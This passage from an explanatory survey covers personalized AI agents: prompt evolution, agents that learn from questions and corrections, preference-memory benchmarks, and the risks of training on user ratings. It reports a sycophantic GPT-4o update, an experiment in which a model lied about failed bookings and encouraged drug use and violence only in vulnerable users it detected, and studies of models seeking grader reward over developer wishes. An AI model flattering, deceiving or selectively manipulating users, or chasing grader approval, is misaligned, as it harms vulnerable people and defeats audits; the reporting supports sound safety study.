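The top three rows of the table are more encouraging. On LaMP-2, the standard description raised accuracy by 10 points over no data, while a random other user's description raised it by only 2. Most of the gain was therefore specific to the user, the reverse of the 60–68–70 example. On LaMP-3, another user's description made predictions worse than no description at all. The frozen model did adapt to people's histories, but the attempt to learn a better way of adapting failed.

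### Why evolution failed

Byrne and colleagues blame the score that evolution optimizes. They measured it on the validation users with the evolved instruction, using either each user's own history or histories shuffled among users. On LaMP-2 the score was 0.833 with the right histories and 0.800 with the wrong ones (p = 0.555). On LaMP-3 it was 0.896 and 0.883 (p = 0.622). If the score really is the same whoever's history the model reads, an optimizer can't use it to learn personal adaptation and can find only better formatting and general advice. The rewritten instructions fit that explanation, since they turned free prose into a structured recipe and added lines about focusing on stable preferences.

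This explanation is plausible, but the test behind it was small. It used two questions for each of 30 users, so the LaMP-2 scores correspond to 50 and 48 right answers out of 60. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −5 to almost +12 points, which includes the 8-point gap between the standard description and a stranger's, measured on 200 test users. The test therefore detected no effect of scrambling on the score, but it doesn't rule one out. An optimizer that judges each rewrite on four users might miss an 8-point effect just as this test did.

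Overfitting to the validation users is better documented. Across nine variants on LaMP-2, validation scores were about 9 points higher than test scores, so reporting only the validation scores would have made the results look like a success. The variant with the best validation score, 87.2%, scored 75.5% on the test, the median of the nine. Longer histories and more training users, up to 40, brought no steady improvement.

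### Frozen prompts and trained weights

MUSE is a good reason for builders who work with a frozen model to start with retrieval and a sensible hand-written instruction, and to use an optimized prompt only if it beats both. Choosing among prompts could do little to help, because for 80% of the LaMP-2 test users, the starting, evolved and swapped-history instructions all led to the right answer or all led to the wrong one.

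The result is much weaker evidence about methods that train weights across users, such as FSPO and Meta Reward Modeling. MUSE could change only the wording of one instruction, and its revisions were guesses based on a list of mistakes. Gradient training receives a signal from every held-out answer and can change how the model uses a history, including in ways that no instruction could describe. Byrne and colleagues explicitly exclude trained weights and soft prompts (learned vectors in place of words) from their claims, and they tested only one model on two tasks with very short answers. Whether trained weights learn to adapt remains open for each method, and the same controls can test it.

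Byrne and colleagues suggest changing the objective so that it penalizes descriptions of the wrong user. One way would be to reward the gap between the score with the right history and the score with the wrong one. But a model could widen that gap by doing worse with the wrong history, as in the example with scores of 60%, 52% and 61%, so the score with the right history has to stay in the objective too.

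### How many answers the control needs

A wrong-user control on too few people will nearly always find nothing. Let $\delta$ be the true gap between the two versions of the model, and $d$ the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

$$n\approx\frac{7.8\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

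questions, each answered by both versions. In the MUSE study, the evolved and swapped-history instructions differed in this way on 27 of 200 LaMP-2 questions, so $d$ was 13.5%. At that rate, an 8-point gap needs about 160 questions. The 2-point gap between 68% and 70% needs about 2,600.

The formula assumes that answers are independent, but answers from the same person usually aren't. Ten answers from each of 260 people would be less informative than one from each of 2,600. A small pilot can therefore show that most of a large gain is personal, but it can't rule out a small personal gain. A gain that takes thousands of users to detect may also be too small for any one of them to notice.

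## Running an adaptive agent with real users

A deployed agent has to learn while it works. It can ask a person what they want before it acts, and the person can correct it afterwards. Questions and corrections prevent different mistakes, so an agent needs both to serve the same person for months.

### Ask, act, correct

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent, PAHF, that uses both kinds of feedback. The language model's weights stay fixed, and each user has a separate store of short notes, such as "favourite drink is herbal tea". The agent handles every request in three steps.

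1. It searches the notes for anything relevant. If it finds nothing and the request is ambiguous, it asks one question and saves the answer.
2. It acts on the request, the notes and the answer.
3. If the user objects, a language model decides whether the objection contains a personal preference. If so, the agent saves it as a new note or merges it into the most similar old one.

Questions help when the agent lacks a note, but a clear note gives it no reason to ask, even if the note is out of date.

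Suppose a user makes 200 requests for a drink and switches from tea to coffee at a random point. An agent that ignores corrections can't tell when the switch happens. Even if it knew the user would switch to coffee, its best plan would be to serve tea for the first 100 requests and coffee for the rest, which would give 50 mistakes on average. An agent that learns from corrections would make one mistake, on the first request after the switch.

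Liang and colleagues prove that an agent using both kinds of feedback makes a number of mistakes that grows at most in proportion to

$$K+\gamma T m^{-k},$$

where $T$ is the number of requests, $K$ the number of times the user's preferences change, $\gamma$ the share of requests that are ambiguous, and $k$ the number of questions per ambiguous request, each with $m$ possible answers. Corrections account for the first term and questions for the second.

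The proof makes the generous assumptions that users always answer truthfully, that one correction reveals the right action, and that each question divides the chance of a mistake by $m$. But a yes-or-no question that narrows four equally likely drinks to two only lowers that chance from 75% to 50%. The proof that corrections are necessary also assumes that a confident agent never asks. An agent that checked an old note with the user every twentieth request would eventually notice the change without being corrected, but it would ask some unnecessary questions.

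### Four phases with simulated users

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF only on simulated users, in four phases. In the first, the agent starts with no notes and learns from questions and corrections over several passes through the same requests. In the second, it gets new requests from the same users and no feedback. In the third, it gets the original requests again, but the users' preferences have changed. The fourth tests the agent on the new preferences, again without feedback.

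In one domain, a robot in a home or office chose among four written actions. There were 40 users, each making 30 requests per phase. Their tastes depended on the situation and were deliberately unusual, so that the agent could not guess them from common sense. For example, a user called Alex normally wanted black coffee but asked for herbal tea when drowsy. The other domain was online shopping, with 20 users each making 45 requests per phase. The agent could buy one of three products or none, and a product was acceptable only if all its features were. Language models simulated the users, but a fixed rule judged the purchases.

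The table shows the share of requests that each agent handled correctly in the two test phases.

| Agent | Robot, before change | Robot, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

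After preferences changed in the robot tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse than one with no notes. It relied on its old notes and rarely asked again. The agent without notes improved, probably because the new preferences were easier to guess, such as Alex wanting an energy drink when drowsy.

This account fits shopping less well, because the questions-only agent did much better at shopping after the change than before. The agent could ask about only one feature per request, so perhaps its notes still had gaps that prompted new questions.

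PAHF's final accuracy was 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points higher than the corrections-only agent's, so asking questions added little by the end. Questions helped mainly on the first pass through the requests, where the agent that could ask did much better because the corrections-only agent had to make a mistake before it could learn anything. Those early mistakes could lead a real user to stop using the agent.

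### A user who switches from tea to coffee

In one of the paper's examples, a user called Avery asks for a favourite drink and, when the agent asks what it is, says herbal tea. When the agent later brings tea, Avery explains that the preference has changed and asks for coffee. PAHF rewrites its note and brings coffee from then on, while the questions-only agent keeps bringing tea.

Avery makes this easy by announcing the change. A real person might only say "coffee, please", which could mean a lasting change or a preference for that day, perhaps after a bad night's sleep. Suppose that on any day a tea drinker has a 1% chance of switching to coffee for good and a 4% chance of wanting coffee just once. After the first request for coffee, the chance of a lasting change is $1/(1+4)$, or 20%. If the user asks for coffee again the next day, it rises to 87%.

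So one signal is too little evidence here, and two are nearly enough. An agent that rewrote its note after the first request would bring the wrong drink the next day 76% of the time, compared with 24% for an agent that stuck with tea. An agent that counted all past choices equally would adapt far too slowly, because after 20 teas it would need 21 coffees to switch.

The agent could also ask whether the change is permanent. It should ask when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by how much the mistake would bother the user, is greater than how much the question would bother them. With a 24% chance of a mistake, the agent should ask if the mistake would bother the user more than about four times as much as the question. A wrong drink probably wouldn't bother them that much, but a mistake in an email to their boss would, so the agent should ask in that case.

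PAHF makes no such calculation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback, and leave this to future work.

### Remembering how someone wants to be helped

People also differ in how they want an agent to behave while it does a job. Some want it to confirm every step, which others find annoying. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these interaction preferences and introduces MemPABench, a benchmark for them.

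It has four simulated users, based on characters from the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with names and places changed so that a model can't recognize them. Each user has 14 preferences, such as how long replies should be and whether the agent may contact them unprompted. Each preference has a setting for work and a setting for personal life, which sometimes differ. The agent spends 99 sessions with each user, covering four months of the user's simulated life. In five of those sessions, something goes wrong and the user changes a setting. For example, the agent might send a message too early, and the user then wants to approve such messages before they are sent.

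Users never name a setting, so the agent has to infer it from their reactions. In the tests, the agent must state the setting it has inferred, so Li and colleagues can assess whether it chose the right behaviour separately from whether it carried that behaviour out.

The study compared four memory systems. File memory keeps a running summary that the agent reads in full every time. Simple RAG stores the raw messages and retrieves those most similar to the user's current message. Mem0 and MemOS also search for relevant memories but are more elaborate. Two further conditions set the limits of what memory could achieve. With No Memory, the agent skips the earlier sessions and relies on its defaults. With Oracle, it receives the correct setting and its definition just before it chooses, so it has nothing to learn or retrieve.

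The table averages over four language models, among them GPT-5.6-Sol.

| Condition | Correct setting | Correct in both contexts, where they differ | Correct both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Simple RAG | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Oracle | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

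Choosing at random would give 45.2% in the first column. Three of the four memory systems did no better than No Memory and hardly better than chance. File memory closed about a fifth of the gap between No Memory and Oracle.

The Oracle results show that the models can choose correctly once they know the preference, so the failures come from what memory supplies. Li and colleagues examined what the agents could see just before they chose. An applicable preference appeared in 54% of the sampled cases with file memory, but in only about 2% (7 of 334) with the three search-based systems. In two cases they traced in detail, all three systems had stored the preference but failed to retrieve it. One user had objected to an unprompted reminder, and Simple RAG retrieved the reminder but not the objection.

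The likely reason is that these systems search with the user's latest message. A request to book a meeting is much more similar to earlier requests about meetings than to a complaint about reminders. The simplest fix is to keep interaction preferences in a short list that the agent always reads, and to search only for facts about the task.

File memory applied preferences too widely. In a personal session, one user asked the agent to handle one task at a time. File memory recorded this as a general rule, and the agent then followed it at work, where the user wanted related topics organized together. Using one setting everywhere always fails the test in the second column, so file memory scored below No Memory there. Each entry in the list should therefore record where the preference came from.

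Agents sometimes chose the correct setting but did not follow it well. For five settings, including terse replies and hidden reasoning, only 60% of Oracle replies followed the setting well after a correct choice, compared with 95% for the other 25 settings. For example, one agent chose to hide its reasoning but then added a section giving three reasons for the date it picked.

These results come from four fictional characters played by one language model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real people. The retrieval and context failures are more likely to carry over, because they result from how the memory systems work.

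### When approval becomes the reward

In PAHF and MemPABench, feedback changes only what the agent remembers about one user. A company can also use feedback in the outer loop, as a reward for training the weights that all users share. The model then learns to produce responses that users approve of, which are not always the ones that help them.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory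 of a user also made the problem worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The reasons testing missed the problem are clearer. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But a trial that measures whether users like a model can't detect sycophancy, because sycophantic behaviour can itself win approval, and no other test measured it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

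### A model that learned whom to deceive

A controlled experiment had already shown that training on user ratings can cause worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a flight booking failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because the user could not see the error and gave a better rating. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

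In those first tests, every user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then reduced this to 2% of users in the therapy conversations. The model learned to recognize these users from their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It still did so when their descriptions no longer called them gullible.

A model that gave harmful advice to everyone would lose the approval of 98% of users. If it adapts to each user, it can give that advice only to the 2% who approve of it and please both groups. Targeted manipulation therefore uses the same skill as personalization, and an agent trained to adapt quickly may need fewer clues about a user to manipulate them.

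Such behaviour is also easy to miss. If 2% of users receive harmful advice, an audit of 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of missing all of them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original model and the one trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable.

The countermeasures worked only partly. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, it led the model to replace the lie with a subtler tactic, talking users out of booking at all.

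All the users were simulated, and some of their reactions were unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often training on real users' ratings would do so. The researchers also gave the trained model nearly identical conversations in which only the user's character differed, and compared the replies. A company could easily run the same check on its own agent, much like a wrong-user control, and look for advice that changes when only the user's vulnerability changes.

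### Does varied training make agents seek reward?

A model might go further and act on what it predicts the grader will reward, even when its users or developers want something else. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to measure because seeking approval and aiming to help often lead to similar behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set the two motives against each other. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward one style of Python code and the developer prefers another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The *grader gap* is the difference between how often the first copy and the second copy write the first style. If the first copy does so 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points. The gap is zero if neither preference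 affects the model's code, and negative if the model follows the developer's preference.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. Honesty also came to depend on the grader. A late version was much more likely to break a promise if it believed that graders rewarded finishing the task at any cost. To check the method, the researchers tested a model that others had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model.

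*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why.

Meta-RL needs many varied training tasks, but in theory this variety could favor reward-seeking, the strategy of working out what the grader wants. Suppose training consists of 1,000 successful episodes. If they all come from one task, a habit that works only on that task gets reinforced 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly across 100 tasks, each such habit gets reinforced only ten times, while reward-seeking could be reinforced in every episode. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough.

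Other recent work offers ways to test the idea. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a small policy on a reward that did not include a certain trait. The trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with the rewarded quality, and rarer when it was negatively correlated. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports that the framework held up across several training setups.

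None of these studies compared a meta-RL agent with an ordinary one, so the connection to meta-RL is an inference. It is plausible because an agent on the circle with a hidden goal is supposed to find out what earns reward. That skill is harmless when the agent is rewarded for standing at the goal, but it could lead the agent to flatter users when the reward is their rating. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same number of steps, some on 10 tasks and others on 1,000, and compare their grader gaps. Until someone runs that test, the risk is a good reason to check for reward-seeking during meta-training, but it doesn't justify using fewer tasks, because agents learn to adapt to new tasks by training on varied ones.

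### Individual or pooled preferences

Given these risks, a company could decide not to personalize and train one model on everyone's preferences. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that this serves an average user who doesn't exist. Such a model follows the majority on each preference, so the more preferences people differ on, the fewer users it fully suits. With three independent preferences, each split 60–40, only 22% of users are in the majority on all three.

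The people who supply the preferences also tend to be Western, educated and English-speaking, so a pooled model favours their norms. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI noted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and that no single default could suit them all.

The gain from personalization varies greatly among studies. It was large in Byrne and colleagues' news test but tiny on the real chatbot preferences that Cai and colleagues used, where personalizing without meta-learning did worse than a pooled model. These results show that personalization isn't guaranteed to be a Pareto improvement, which helps some users and harms none, although Gârbacea describes it as one.

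There are also objections that better accuracy wouldn't answer.

**Echo chambers.** An agent that learns someone's opinions may keep confirming them, and people may lose the shared facts that public debate depends on. Gârbacea replies that a system can satisfy preferences while still showing people a range of views, and that many users would want this. Pooled models narrow debate too. In one study Gârbacea cites, nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on a contested question after their writers used a language model extensively. This counts against pooled models, but it doesn't show that a personalized system would keep showing people a range of views under commercial pressure to please them.

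**Privacy.** A profile of someone's preferences can reveal their politics, health or sexuality, even if they never mention these subjects. Gârbacea recommends collecting less data, giving users the right to see and delete their data, and using techniques such as federated learning, which trains on users' own devices, and differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individuals. These techniques can stop other people from learning about a user through a shared model, but the agent still needs to know the user's preferences to act on them, so limits on what it stores matter more.

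**Harm to third parties.** A user may want an agent to spread falsehoods or help mistreat someone else. Gârbacea's answer is *bounded personalization*, in which style can vary between users but accuracy and safety rules can't. This seems right in principle, but the boundary is less clear than it sounds because Gârbacea lets emphasis vary too. Williams and colleagues' model encouraged risky choices partly by leaving out their negative consequences, which is a change of emphasis.

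Gârbacea is least convincing on manipulation, replying that pooled models also influence people by imposing the majority's norms on everyone. But as Williams and colleagues point out, a pooled model trained on paid annotators usually has no information about who will judge its answers, so it can't learn to exploit a particular person's weaknesses. Personalization removes this protection by giving the model information about the person.

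Individual preferences are therefore worth learning where mistakes do little harm and affect only the user, such as in the length and tone of replies. They are less worth learning the more they affect what the user believes or what happens to other people.

### What feedback may change

Gârbacea sorts behaviour into what an agent may freely personalize, what needs safeguards and what must stay the same for everyone. The table extends these categories to an agent that acts on a user's behalf.

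| Subject of the feedback | What it may change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, length, format, technical level | The user's notes, at once | The user can reverse it |
| When the agent may act without asking | The notes for that context only | Actions that affect others or can't be undone still need approval |
| Contested or emotional topics | How the agent presents the matter | Risks and opposing arguments stay in |
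| Facts, safety rules, treatment of other people | Nothing by itself | The agent checks a disputed fact against evidence |

The last row also applies when a user says that a correct answer is wrong. The agent should recheck the answer and change it only if it finds an error. It can save the user's preference for shorter explanations, but not a mistaken claim about a fact, such as the boiling point of water.

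Ratings need a stricter rule than notes because they can change the model for every user. A thumbs-down is useful for finding conversations that went wrong. Before a thumbs-up becomes a reward, someone should check that the conversation deserved it, especially if the user could not see what the agent had done. In the booking experiment, the user's rating rewarded the agent for lying about a failed booking. A reviewer would have caught the lie by checking the booking record.

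### Undoing a wrong inference

Some of the agent's inferences will be wrong, so it should store them in a form that people can inspect and reverse. PAHF's notes are in plain language, so people can inspect them. But when PAHF merges a correction into an old note, the new text replaces the old, so a misunderstanding can erase a preference that was right.

It is safer to keep each piece of feedback in the user's own words, with its date and context, and to generate the current note from those records. If "coffee, please" turns out to have been a one-off, the agent can delete that record and go back to tea. The user should be able to see the note, correct it and switch it off. When an important action depends on an old or inferred preference, the agent can mention that preference: "I'm booking an aisle seat, as you asked in March." A user who has changed their mind can object before the agent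 acts.

Feedback is much harder to remove once it has been used to train shared weights. Deleting a user's rating doesn't undo that training, so the practical remedy is to restore an earlier model. OpenAI's full rollback took about a day and returned every user to the previous version, including any the update had served better.
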